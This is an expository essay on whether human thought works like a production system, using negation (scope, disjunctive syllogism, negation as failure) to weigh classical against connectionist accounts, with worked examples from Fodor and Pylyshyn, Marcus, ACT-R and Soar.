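# Is human thought a production system? The argument from negation

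## What production systems and negation are

A production system is a set of if-then rules that read and change the contents of a temporary memory. Programmers have used production systems to help doctors identify infections and to configure computers, and some cognitive scientists think that human thought is a production system too. On their view, a person who subtracts two numbers or looks for a lost key is applying a series of small rules, each of which takes effect when its conditions are met. Other cognitive scientists think that the mind works without such rules, by spreading activity through a network of simple units. In the early 2000s, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Cognitive Architecture* that whether the mind manipulates symbols was one of the central controversies in cognitive science.

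Negation matters to this dispute because it looks like a clear case of thinking with a symbol. A person can think that the key is not in the drawer, but a mental picture of an empty drawer does not amount to that thought, since the same picture would equally fit the thought that the drawer contains no stamps. The word "not" also makes the same contribution wherever it occurs, and people can apparently negate any thought they can have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), every human language has a means of negation, while otherwise complex systems of animal communication lack one. One natural explanation is that the mind has something like a word for "not" and combines it with other thoughts. Even if that explanation is right, it may not favour production rules over other ways of handling symbols.

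### The parts and the cycle of a production system

A production system has a working memory, a set of production rules and a cycle that applies the rules to the memory. Working memory is a temporary store of facts and goals. (Psychologists usually reserve the phrase for something much smaller, so Schunn and Klahr, in *Stances*, prefer "declarative memory".) A production rule pairs a condition with an action that changes working memory or produces behaviour. On each cycle, the system finds every rule whose condition matches working memory, selects one, and fires it by carrying out its action. The system then repeats the cycle on the altered memory until no rule matches.

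Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Rules in Production Systems*, give an example with two rules, which together lay out bricks in order of size. Working memory starts with three bricks in a heap (A of size 10, B of size 30, C of size 20) and a counter that stands at 1. In plain English the rules are:

- If a brick is in the heap, and the heap contains no larger brick, and no brick is in the hand, then move that brick to the hand.
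- If a brick is in the hand, then put it in the place whose number is on the counter, and raise the counter by one.

At the start only brick B satisfies the rule for picking up, so B goes to the hand. The hand is now full, so that rule no longer matches, but the rule for putting down does, and B goes to place 1. Then C goes to place 2 and A to place 3. After six firings the heap and the hand are empty, so no rule matches and the system stops.

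The state of working memory determines the order of these steps, which nobody wrote down. In an ordinary program, by contrast, the procedure now running usually determines what happens next. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, point out that a production system keeps no separate record of its progress. It checks its rules against the whole memory on every cycle, so any change in the memory can redirect it at the next step. The drawback is that all this matching takes computing time.

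In the brick example, only one rule can match at a time. When several match, as often happens, the system needs a policy for choosing between them, which modellers call conflict resolution. Robert Kowalski's chapter *The Louse and the Mars Explorer* imagines a wood louse with three rules: if the way ahead is clear, move forward; if there is an obstacle, turn right; if tired, stop. When the louse is tired and its path is clear, two rules match, and it cannot follow both. One solution is to give the stopping rule a higher priority. Other systems choose the rule with the most specific conditions, or the one that matches the newest item in memory. A production rule therefore differs from the "if-then" of logic, in which the conclusion follows from the conditions whatever else is true, because it only proposes an action and the system may choose a competing rule instead.

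The logician Emil Post devised production systems and published them in 1943. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he intended his "canonical systems" to cover any algorithmic procedure for manipulating symbols. Allen Newell, one of the founders of cognitive science, made production systems a model of human thinking in the early 1970s, and the later modelling programs Soar and ACT-R are based on the same idea. As Davis and King note, a production system can compute anything a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can, and so can an ordinary program. If a production system can perform a mental task, that is therefore weak evidence that people perform it in the same way.

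### Connectionist networks

A connectionist network is a system of simple units that pass activation along weighted connections. Each unit's activation is a number. To update it, the unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of their connection and adds up the results: w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, where the w's are weights and the a's are activations. It then adjusts the sum, for instance by setting it to zero unless it passes a threshold. Suppose that a unit has a threshold of 0.5 and two inputs, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5. If both inputs are at 1, the sum is 0.3 and the unit stays off. If the second input drops to 0, the sum rises to 0.8 and the unit turns on.

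Designers rarely choose the weights by hand. In the most common training method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes it, the weights start at random values. The trainer presents an example and compares the network's output with the right answer, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network may also give good answers to examples outside its training set.

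A network of this kind can behave as if it followed a rule without storing one. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on the past tenses of 460 English verbs, most of them regular. During training it produced forms such as "broked", much as children do. It mastered the verbs in about 200 rounds and did fairly well on new ones. Yet no single unit or weight stood for the instruction "add -ed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the network failed on some unfamiliar regular verbs, and took this as a sign that networks associate examples and do not master general rules. Negation raises the same issue more sharply, since "not" seems to apply to any thought, including thoughts nobody has had before.

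Negative weights let one unit suppress another, but suppression alone is not enough for negation. If activations run from 0 to 1, a suppressed unit for "the key is in the drawer" is off, as it would be if the question had never come up.

### What negation demands of a mind

In logic, negation is an operation on a single proposition, something true or false. It turns a true proposition into a false one and vice versa. It can also apply to its own results, so "it is not the case that the key is not in the drawer" means that the key is in the drawer. Much of what people and animals do looks like negation but requires less than this.

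A baby who pushes a spoon away is refusing it. The gesture expresses what the baby wants, and a want is neither true nor false. Noticing an absence requires more. Someone who expects milk in the fridge and finds a bare shelf has to keep the expectation in mind and notice that the shelf does not match it. Even so, detecting that mismatch might not require a general symbol for "not". *The road to negation*, a 2025 comparison of five languages, describes earlier research that treats refusal and non-existence as tied to the immediate situation, unlike more abstract uses such as denial. *Grasping the Alternative* reports that many children say "no" in the simpler ways from about twelve months and begin to deny statements a year or more later.

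Taking two properties to be incompatible comes closer to logical negation. A creature that treats white and black as excluding each other can rule out black when it sees that a ball is white all over. Logicians call such properties contraries, which cannot both hold of the same thing but can both fail to hold, as they do for a grey ball. "Black" and "not black" are contradictories, and exactly one of them holds of any given ball. A grasp of incompatible colours alone gives the creature no way to represent a ball when it knows only that the ball is not black, because representing it as white, grey or green would commit the creature to more than that.

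Negation is different from the act of denial. Denying a proposition means treating it as false, which requires understanding the proposition while rejecting it. Someone who says "if the key is not in the drawer, I left it at work" has denied nothing, and may well believe that the key is in the drawer. The "not" is part of the content of the thought, where it affects what would follow. The logician Gottlob Frege concluded from such cases that thoughts can have negative components and that logic does not need a separate kind of negative judgement. A theory that explains only how people reject statements would therefore leave out the negations inside larger thoughts.

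### Scope

The scope of "not" is the part of a thought or sentence it applies to. "Not red but round" and "red but not round" use the same words but describe different things, because "not" applies to "red" in the first and to "round" in the second. In "not both red and round", "not" has a wider scope than in either of these, because it applies to the whole combination.

| Object | Not red but round | Red but not round | Not both red and round |
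|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | no | no | no |
| Blue ball | yes | no | yes |
| Red brick | no | yes | yes |
| Blue brick | no | no | yes |

A mind that merely had the ideas of red, round and "not" active together could not tell these descriptions apart. To do so, it would also have to represent what the "not" applies to, which is called its scope. Grammar does not always make the scope clear. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left or that some people stayed, and "you can not go" may give permission to stay or forbid departure. A listener who picks one reading supplies a scope that the words alone did not determine.

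### The key in the drawer or the coat

Disjunctive syllogism is the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". For example, if the key is in the drawer or the coat, and it is not in the drawer, then it is in the coat. The inference works the same way for any subject matter. A detective uses it to narrow two suspects to one, and a mathematician uses it to conclude that a number is even from "this number is odd or even" and "it is not odd".

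The inference is a useful test because a person can search the coat without having inferred that the key is there. Someone might look in the drawer, find nothing and try the next likely place, without becoming any surer that the key is in the coat. Someone who draws the inference concludes from the empty drawer that the key is in the coat, which was only a possibility before.

A production rule for the inference is easy to write: if working memory contains "A or B" and "not A", then add B. The "not A" condition requires an explicit negation, a stored representation that something is not so. Production systems also have a simpler device that is easily confused with this, which Brachman and Levesque call negation as failure. A negated condition of this kind succeeds whenever a search of working memory finds no matching item. The brick-sorting rule for picking up uses such conditions ("the heap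 contains no larger brick", "no brick is in the hand"), and they work because working memory lists every brick. Applied to the key, the rule "if memory contains 'A or B' and has no record of A, then add B" would add that the key is in the coat before anybody had opened the drawer. By the same reasoning, it would add that the key is in the drawer before anybody had tried the coat. The inference requires having found out that the key is not in the drawer, which is different from having no record that it is there.

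### Three claims about thought

People who appeal to negation in arguments about the mind may be defending any of three claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. Thoughts have constituents. A constituent is a meaningful part that is present whenever the whole is. On this claim, the thought that the key is not in the drawer literally contains the thought that the key is in the drawer, together with something that means "not".
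2. Mental processes respond to that structure. The thinker moves to "it is in the coat" because of how the premises are built, which is why the same process works for suspects and numbers.
3. Those processes are production rules, which match their conditions against a working memory, compete for selection, and fire.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A clerk who files English sentences by length handles things that have constituents but ignores those constituents. An ordinary program could inspect "A or B", check whether "not A" is on record and return B, in an order its programmer fixed in advance. Its steps would respond to structure without being production rules. Accordingly, Fodor and Pylyshyn, two leading critics of connectionism, define a "classical" mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* by constituents and structure-sensitive processes alone, and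 do not require it to follow explicit rules.

A production system also does not require representations with constituents. The wood louse runs on production rules, yet its observations ("clear ahead", "tired") can be single signals with no meaningful parts. The stronger claim about human thought is that production rules operate on structured thoughts and actually generate behaviour. By contrast, one can describe a thermostat with the rule "if the room is more than two degrees too cold, turn on the heat", as Kowalski does, without supposing that the thermostat contains and uses that rule.

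An argument from negation can therefore establish that thoughts have constituents but leave open whether production rules operate on them. If people reliably distinguish "not red but round" from "red but not round", their minds must keep track of scope, and constituents are one way to do so. If they draw the inference about the key equally well with unfamiliar subject matter, that is some evidence that the process responds to form. Neither finding would favour a cycle of matching, selecting and firing over an ordinary program that handled the same structures. Evidence for production rules would have to come from signs of the cycle itself, such as how long successive steps take or what mistakes people make when working memory loses an item.

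## The argument from negation to symbols in the mind

One argument for structured symbols in the mind starts from people's apparent ability to negate any thought they have. Classicists hold that the mind works on such symbols. They believe that people think in a language of thought, an inner system whose representations have parts and a grammar, as sentences do. If one of its symbols means "not" and can attach to any sentence in the system, a person who acquires a new thought can negate it at once.

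Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical mind as one whose thoughts have constituents and whose processes respond to that structure. The meaning of a complex thought depends on what its constituents mean and how they fit together. A process that responds to structure might take any representation of the form "P and Q" and produce P. Given "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", it would produce "A or B or C", which stands in the place of P. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean both conditions literally. The parts of a thought correspond to physical parts of a brain state, and those physical parts cause what the thinker does next.

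With "not" in place of "and", the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who can think something can also think that it is not so.
2. To think that something is not so, a person has to represent the original thought and mark what the "not" applies to.
3. Associations between ideas cannot do this, and neither can unstructured sets of features.
4. Therefore thoughts have constituents, one of which means "not".

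Fodor and Pylyshyn never give the argument in this form. Their main examples involve "and" and relations such as loving. Negation appears only in a footnote that uses disjunctive syllogism and as a minus sign in a list of features. Some steps of their reasoning apply to "not" better than others.

### Can people negate every thought?

Read strictly, the first premise implies that people can negate a thought any number of times, because each negation is itself a thought they can negate. In practice, most people slow down at "it is not the case that the key is not in the drawer", and nobody could follow a sentence with fifty negations.

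A similar problem arises for clauses inside clauses. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and concluded that unlimited embedding is not essential to human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that memory limits what people can do with what they know. More time, or a pencil and paper, often helps, which suggests that people's underlying ability exceeds their unaided performance. But someone with a pencil could handle fifty negations by crossing out the written words in pairs, without thinking a thought that contains fifty negations.

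The argument does not need unlimited negation. Fodor and Pylyshyn prefer to argue from systematicity, which means that people who can think one thought tend to be able to think related ones. We do not meet native speakers who understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might have gaps of that kind, because any page can be learned without the others. A tourist might know how to say that it is raining but not how to say that it isn't. Ordinary adults do not seem to have such gaps in their thinking, so this weaker version of the first premise is hard to deny.

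The evidence for the premise comes mostly from language. Speakers can put "not" into almost any statement, and understanding a statement presumably involves thinking the thought it expresses. The premise needs separate support for creatures that do not speak. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey is sceptical that infants have logical concepts such as "or" before they learn to talk. Fodor and Pylyshyn are willing to bet that an animal able to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose a triangle larger than a square. Even if they are right, swapping two shapes does not require negation.

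### Does a negation contain the thought it negates?

The second premise depends on Fodor and Pylyshyn's contrast between two simple machines that both infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node (a unit or group of units that stands for something) labelled "A and B", which excites another node labelled "A". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P.

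Both machines get the right answer, but the classical machine's expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", whereas the other machine's node labelled "A and B" has no part that means A. Only the label has such a part, and the label has no effect on how the machine runs. Renaming the node would not change how activation flows, but changing the symbols on the classical machine's tape would change how that machine behaves.

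A network could treat negation in the same way. Suppose that a node labelled "the key is not in the drawer" and a node labelled "the key is in the drawer" suppress each other, so that the network never settles with both active. The first node is active if a search has shown that the drawer is empty, and neither is active if the question has never come up. The network therefore has an explicit negation without any part that means "not". Similarly, a red flag on a beach means that swimming is not safe, though no piece of the flag means "not".

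So the second premise is false of any single thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept in a footnote that a thought's content may be complex even if the representation that carries it is simple. The case for constituents has to come from the whole range of thoughts that people can negate. The network does not ensure that a mind with a node for a thought also has a node for its negation. Such a mind might have both nodes for a thought about the key but only one for a thought about the umbrella.

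Fodor and Pylyshyn press this objection hard for "and". If each inference depends on its own nodes and links, there could be minds that simplify premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six, or minds that simplify only premises they acquired on a Tuesday. Classicists can tolerate some gaps. In their footnote on disjunctive syllogism, Fodor and Pylyshyn say it would not be surprising if a mind could infer A from "A or B" and "not B" but could not rule out four possibilities out of five, because the longer inference is more complex. They would find it much harder to explain a detective who could use the inference to eliminate suspects but not to eliminate drawers in a search.

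A connectionist might add the assumption that every node for a thought comes with a node for its negation. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered in 1988 that something has to make minds this way, and that classical architecture was the only known mechanism that could. Their argument is therefore an inference to the best available explanation. It would lose much of its force if someone showed how a brain or a network could come to negate thoughts so generally without constituents.

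### Why a set of features loses the scope

Some connectionists proposed representing a thought as a set of active features. The thought that John loves Mary would be the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, where "agent" marks the one who loves and "patient" the one who is loved. Each feature is a single unit with no parts, so "John-agent" is no more closely related to "John-patient" than to "has a handle".

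This works until two such thoughts occur together. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally becomes:

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

As Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary becomes the same set as the thought that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally, because the set doesn't record who loves whom.

One remedy is to use more specific features, such as "John as lover of Mary", but then a mind needs roughly as many features as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even these features would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Another remedy is to give the features parts and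 a grammar, but that amounts to the classical view.

This argument applies directly to the scope of "not", since "not red but round" and "red but not round" both become {not, red, round}. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not apply it this way.

The natural repair is to give each feature a plus or a minus, which distinguishes the two thoughts as {−red, +round} and {+red, −round}. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention this notation when they describe how a connectionist might define a bachelor, with a minus for "married". But no set of signed features can express "not both red and round", which fits blue balls, red bricks and blue bricks but not red balls. A set that gives a sign to both features fits only one of these four kinds, a set that gives a sign to one fits two, and an empty set fits all four. No set fits exactly three, because each minus applies to a single feature, not a combination.

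A special feature for "not both red and round" would fix this one case. But with n yes-or-no properties, there are 2ⁿ kinds of object, and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ ways to divide them into those that fit a description and those that do not. That makes 16 possible descriptions for two properties, 256 for three and more than four billion for five. "Not" and "and" can express them all. Nobody will ever think most of these thoughts, but people can understand a new one of moderate length as soon as they hear it, which a stock of ready-made features would not explain.

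Associations can't mark the scope of "not" either. In an associative theory, one idea calls up another more readily the more often the two have occurred together. A strong link between "not" and "red" would therefore take many experiences to build up, but a person can think "not red but round" and then "red but not round" within a few seconds. The third premise is therefore right about associations and unordered sets, but it does not cover a network that also records, from moment to moment, which features the "not" applies to.

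### Pictures and maps

Mental pictures are a harder case, because they do have meaningful parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume took mental representations to be rather like pictures, and that the parts of a picture of a horse are generally pictures of parts of a horse. They still think Hume's theory fails, because association, his main account of how one idea leads to another, makes no use of those parts.

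Negation raises a further problem because no part of an ordinary picture depicts "not". To picture that the key is not in the drawer, a person has to picture something else, such as an empty drawer or a drawer full of socks. Either picture is more specific than the thought, because the thought leaves open what the drawer does contain.

Conventions can make up for this to some extent. A red bar across a drawing of a cigarette means "no smoking". A railway map usually marks every station, so a bare stretch of line means no station. These examples show that something other than a sentence can express a negative, but they do little to undermine the classicist's position. The bar is not a picture of anything, and it has the same effect across a cigarette, a dog or a bicycle. That makes it very close to what classicists mean by a symbol for "not".

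The railway map has no such symbol, but it works only because it is complete. The negated conditions of a production system depend on completeness in the same way. On a half-finished map, a blank might mean that there is no station or that the surveyor has not been there yet. Blanks are also of little use for expressing an absence within a larger thought. A traveller who thinks "if there is no station at the bridge, there is one at the mill" cannot show this on the map, because either leaving the bridge blank or marking a station there would settle whether there is one.

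### Negating a thought for the first time

People readily extend general rules to things they have never met. If someone tells them "if glork then frum", and then "glork", they conclude "frum". Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, attributes this ability to variables, placeholders that can stand for any member of a class. A rule for negation could likewise begin "for any thought P", so it would apply to a thought about glorks as soon as the person had one.

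Marcus asks whether a network without variables could learn such a rule from examples. In his test case, the inputs are strings of five digits. The training set has fifteen of them, all ending in 0, and the correct output is always the same as the input, so the output for 00010 is 00010. The network is then tested on a new input, 11111. In informal tests, Marcus found that people consistently answer 11111, as if they had learned the rule "copy the string". The answer 11110 fits the examples equally well, since every correct output so far has ended in 0, but a model of human thinking should give the answer that people give.

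According to Marcus, the networks that psychologists were then using could not learn to do so. He defines a network's training space as the set of inputs in which each feature has a value that it also had somewhere in training. If a network is trained on 101 and 011, then 111 is inside its training space, because each position has held a 1. In the five-digit task, 11111 is outside the training space, because the last position has never held a 1.

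The usual training method adjusts each weight using only information available at that connection. While the last input unit is off, it contributes nothing to the output, so the method doesn't change the weights leading out of it. Meanwhile, the last output unit learns to stay off. Training on the first four positions therefore doesn't teach the network to copy the fifth.

Whether the same problem affects negation depends on how a network codes thoughts. If every thought has its own unit, a new thought lies outside the training space, and practice in negating old thoughts will not help. If thoughts share features, and all the features of the new thought occurred in training, the new thought lies inside the training space and the argument does not apply. Marcus also restricts his claim to two designs popular in the 1990s, so later designs need separate tests. The two are feedforward networks,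 in which activation travels in one direction only, and simple recurrent networks, which also feed back a copy of their previous internal state.

He does not object to networks as such, and suggests that one way to build variables into a network is to give each variable its own bank of units. A network could then have one bank for whatever "not" applies to and another for the rest of the description. For "not red but round", red would go in the first bank and round in the second. For "red but not round", they would switch places, and for "not both red and round", both would go in the first. This handles all three descriptions that the plain set could not. The network would still need more banks for "it is not true that the ball is red but not round", where one "not" falls inside the scope of another.

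### Six marks of a language of thought

In the 1980s the main alternative to the language of thought was a theory without structured representations, so evidence of structure seemed to settle the matter. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argued in *The Best Game in Town* (2023) that such evidence is no longer enough, since images and maps have structure too. They characterise a language of thought by six properties. A system may lack some of them, but they expect the properties to occur together, so finding one makes the others more likely.

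| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One part can go while the others stay | Removing "square" from "that is a pink square object" leaves "pink" intact, whereas in a picture the same patch shows both colour and shape |
| Role-filler independence | A part stays the same in any role, and a role stays the same whatever fills it | "John" in "John loves Mary" and in "Mary loves John" |
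| Predicate-argument structure | The representation applies a property to something, and the result is true or false | "John smokes" |
| Logical operators | Symbols such as NOT, AND, OR and IF combine with other representations | "Not: the key is in the drawer" |
| Inferential promiscuity | The representations are available for automatic inference, without help from a spoken language | Moving from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" without deliberate effort |
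| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for a category without giving any details | BOTTLE, with no particular shape or colour |

Logical operators belong on the list because they are discrete constituents. NOT, for example, is a separate part that stays the same whatever it negates. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues add that an operator can apply to things that are not sentence-like. A process that goes from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" would work just as well if A and B were symbols without parts, or even maps.

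This last point limits what negation can prove. Suppose a person has a mental map of the house with the key marked in the drawer, and attaches NOT to the whole map. That person could rule out the drawer and search the coat without having separate symbols for the key and the drawer. Negating whole thoughts is evidence for a NOT and for something it attaches to. Evidence for smaller parts has to come from elsewhere, such as thoughts like "not red but round", in which "not" applies to one part but not the other.

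Some of Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' evidence that mental representations have smaller parts comes from visual memory. People who have seen several objects can forget the colour of one while remembering its orientation, and sometimes they assign a feature of one object to another. With pictures of real objects, they remember or forget whether a book was open independently of its colour. This suggests that visual memory stores an object's features as separate parts. But as far as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues know, nobody has studied whether these representations include logical operators. The evidence from visual memory therefore supports a mental NOT only indirectly, through the prediction that the six properties occur together.

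Several critics complained that the properties are so loose that almost anything would qualify as a language of thought. Roskies and Allen, for example, argued that the list would let in feature maps, which early vision is thought to use to register single features such as colour across a scene. In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, a reply to thirty commentators, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum answer that two separate representations count as constituents only if they combine into a larger representation and remain distinct inside it. The evidence from visual memory could also have come out differently. If memory stored an object's features as a single package, as researchers once thought, the features should fade together, but they do not.

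That is a good answer to the charge that the theory is empty, at least for vision. The three philosophers are less sure why the six properties should go together. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the properties define a language of thought or are signs of some deeper mechanism. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues lean towards a deeper mechanism but admit that they do not know. They also do not assume that mental operators work just like those of formal logic or English, which helps them answer Gary Lupyan's objection that people find logical reasoning too hard for creatures equipped with such operators. But without that assumption, the hypothesis of a mental NOT is harder to test, because it no longer predicts exactly how people will handle negation.

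### Does the structure have to be a symbol?

The evidence so far supports the modest conclusion that adults' minds keep track of what "not" applies to. The argument's official conclusion is stronger because it requires constituents.

These are different requirements, because a numerical code can keep track of the scope of "not" without having constituents. Suppose red is property 1 and round is property 2, and we code a description as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ, where a is the number of the property that "not" applies to and b is the number of the property that the object has. "Not red but round" becomes 2¹ × 3² = 18, and "red but not round" becomes 2² × 3¹ = 12. Since each number has only one prime factorization, anyone who knows the code can work out from 18 that "not" applies to "red". But if we represent 18 with a heap of eighteen pebbles, no part of the heap means "red" or "not".

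A classicist can reply that a code is useless until something reads it. If a mind has to turn 18 back into "not", "red" and "round" before it can reason, then its reasoning operates on constituents, and the number only stores them. This is reasonable, but it depends on whether human minds do unpack their codes before using them. Some connectionists use vectors in a similar way, as tensor products, and David Chalmers has argued that a system could have structured representations even though its basic computations operate on something smaller than symbols. Thinking about negation in the abstract cannot show which way human minds work.

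Marcus later suggested in *Cognitive Architecture* that whether ordinary networks have "symbols" is largely a matter of definition. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a system can represent and what it can do with those representations. So he divides the symbolic view into three hypotheses that could be true or false separately: that the mind represents abstract relations between variables, that its representations can nest inside one another, and that it distinguishes individuals from kinds.

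Negation is relevant to the first two. A "not" that applies to any thought behaves like an operation on a variable, and "it is not the case that the key is not in the drawer" has one negation nested inside another. Neither fact obviously bears on whether the mind distinguishes Felix from cats in general, or on whether it uses production rules to manipulate its symbols. Marcus also concedes that he cannot prove that the mind manipulates symbols and can only show that the alternatives proposed so far are inadequate. The argument from negation has the same weakness, since its third premise rules out associations and unordered sets but not every system that lacks a symbol for "not".

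## The view that thinking runs on production rules

The claim that people think with production rules predicts very little about them by itself, because production systems are so flexible. Its defenders make it testable by specifying how long a cycle takes, what working memory can hold, how the system chooses between rules and how it acquires new ones. Together these details describe a cognitive architecture, the fixed machinery of a mind, which relates to a person's knowledge roughly as a computer's hardware relates to its programs.

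In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) argue for theories of the whole cognitive system. Psychologists normally study memory, perception or decision making in isolation, but almost any complete task uses all of them. A person who subtracts two numbers has to read them, recall facts about digits, decide what to do next and write down the answer. A theory of memory can leave the other steps vague, but a simulation of the whole task will not run until its designers have specified every step.

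### One mechanism for many tasks

Newell and Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, asked people to think aloud while they solved puzzles, then wrote production systems to reproduce their steps in the same order. Newell later built Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and the psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R. These researchers share the view that a single cycle of matching and firing rules explains how people solve new problems, use skills and learn.

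Soar shows how this works for problem solving. According to its manual, Soar is built on the assumption that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour consists of choosing operators and applying them to a state. A state represents the current situation, and an operator is a physical or mental action that changes it. In the manual's example, three blocks stand on a table and the goal is to stack them in a certain order. Each block could go on either of the others, so the rules propose six moves. Further rules may mark some moves as better than others. If they mark several as equally good, Soar picks one at random, but if nothing settles the choice, it reaches an impasse. It then creates a subgoal of choosing a move, which it might achieve by simulating each one, so planning needs no separate mechanism.

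ACT-R can learn a new rule by merging two rules that fire in succession and removing the memory retrieval between them (Laird, 2021, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). Suppose that a child has one rule that responds to "3 + 4" by retrieving the sum from long-term memory, and another that writes down the retrieved sum. Merging them produces a rule that responds to "3 + 4" by writing 7. The new rule starts with a low priority and replaces the original pair only after ACT-R has created it again many times. The theory therefore predicts that practice makes people gradually faster, and that some of the gain is specific to the problems they practised, since the new rule doesn't help with 6 + 8. Researchers still explain skill in this way. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) extends the account to controlling one's own thinking, where a cue such as "focus" might trigger a practised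 rule.

### How ACT-R and Soar fire their rules

In ACT-R, many rules may match at once but only one fires, usually the one that has been most useful in the past. Soar fires matching rules in parallel, but these mostly help select an operator, and Soar applies only one operator at a time. Both programs model a person as taking about 50 milliseconds to select and carry out each basic step.

| | ACT-R | Soar |
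|---|---|---|
| Choice at each step | One rule | One operator, which several rules propose, compare and apply |
| Working memory | A fixed set of buffers, each holding one structured item | Any number of linked items |
| When no choice is possible | No signal that rules can read | An impasse and a new subproblem |
| When a learned rule takes effect | After many repetitions | Immediately |

These differences matter when modellers compare the programs with people. Laird reports that, to model human learning closely, his group had to alter Soar so that it had to learn a rule several times before using it. That supports ACT-R's slower method. But ACT-R's working memory is so small that it must keep storing intermediate results in long-term memory and recalling them, and Laird leaves open whether a system with that limit could manage the more complex kinds of thought that Soar can.

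### Predicting reaction times

One well-tested ACT-R model concerns the fan effect, in which people take longer to recognise a fact about something the more facts they have learned about it. Anderson reported the effect in 1974. Participants memorised sentences that put a person in a place, such as "the hippie is in the park", and then judged as fast as they could whether test sentences were among them. They took an average of 1.11 seconds to recognise a sentence if its person and place each appeared in only one memorised sentence, and 1.36 seconds if each appeared in three.

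The ACT-R tutorial includes a model of this experiment. Its rules take in a test sentence, request a match from memory and respond. Retrieval takes 0.63e⁻ᴬ seconds, where A is the activation of the matching sentence, and everything else takes 0.845 seconds. The person and the place each add 0.5 × (1.6 − ln(n + 1)) to A, where n is the number of memorised sentences in which that person or place appears. If the person and the place each appear once, A is 0.91, retrieval takes 0.25 seconds and the total is 1.10 seconds. If each appears three times, A is 0.21, retrieval takes 0.51 seconds and the total is 1.35 seconds.

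Both predictions are within about 0.01 seconds of the data. Across all 18 conditions, including those with sentences participants had not memorised, the correlation between predicted and observed times is 0.86, and the typical error is about 0.05 seconds. The model is less accurate for the slowest rejections. In two conditions, participants took 1.47 seconds to reject a new sentence, but the model predicts 1.37 and 1.41 seconds.

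The modellers chose the constants to fit these data, but they used the same constants for every condition. A more serious limitation is that the rules add the same amount of time in every condition, so the equations for memory produce all the differences between conditions. The fit therefore supports ACT-R's account of memory more directly than its production rules.

The model also rejects new sentences without storing any negation. It recalls a memorised sentence about the same person or place, finds that the other half does not match, and answers "no".

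### Three ways for a rule to respond to "not"

Rules can respond to mismatches, missing items or stored negations, and these conditions succeed in different circumstances. The Soar manual gives an example of a mismatch, a rule that proposes driving a car if it is a convertible and its colour is something other than rust. This rule needs a colour on record. A negated condition would only require that no record says the car is rust-coloured. A rule could also look for an explicit negation, "not rust-coloured".

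| What working memory holds about the car's colour | Recorded colour differs from rust | No record of rust | Stored "not rust-coloured" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | no | no | no |
| Blue | yes | yes | no |
| Only "not rust-coloured" | no | yes | yes |
| Nothing | no | yes | no |

The negated condition gives the same result for the last two rows, so it cannot distinguish a buyer who has learned that the car is not rust-coloured from one who has never asked.

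A negation can apply to a single condition or to a group of conditions. Suppose that block A is on block B, which is on the table, and that a rule should fire only when nothing is on the table. A rule that looks for something resting on an object that is not a table would wrongly fire, because A is resting on B. The manual's solution is to negate the whole group of conditions, so that the rule fires only if memory contains no case of something resting on a table.

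A production system can therefore keep track of what a "not" applies to, but in this example it does so inside a rule. When the rule fires, it adds a single item to memory with the label "nothing-ontop-table" and the value "true". The label contains the word "nothing", but Soar treats it only as a name, so the structure of the negation does not pass into working memory.

### The key example, worked twice

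Suppose that working memory contains "the key is in the drawer or the coat", and nobody has looked in either place. One rule uses a negated condition:

- If memory contains "the key is in the drawer or the coat" and has no record that the key is in the drawer, then add "the key is in the coat".

This rule fires while the drawer is still shut, and so would the reverse rule, which concludes "drawer" when there is no record of "coat". Given both rules, ACT-R would fire one, which would stop the other from matching, so its answer would depend on which rule it selected. Soar could fire both at once and add both conclusions, each of which would then make the other rule's negated condition false.

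Soar's next step depends on how it treats these conclusions. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes rules whose results last only as long as their conditions hold. For example, a robot may propose moving forward because there is no obstacle in its path, then withdraw the proposal when one comes into range. If the two rules about the key worked like this, Soar would withdraw both conclusions, both rules would match again, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. With only the first rule, Soar would correct its mistake by withdrawing "coat" if the key turned up in the drawer, but the conclusion would still have had no support when Soar drew it.

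The second version requires an explicit negation:

- If memory contains "the key is in the drawer or the coat" and "not (the key is in the drawer)", then add "the key is in the coat".

This rule does nothing until another rule stores the negation "not (the key is in the drawer)". That second rule fires if the search of the drawer is finished and no key is in view. The inference rule then matches and adds "coat". If the search finds the key, no negation is stored and the inference rule never fires.

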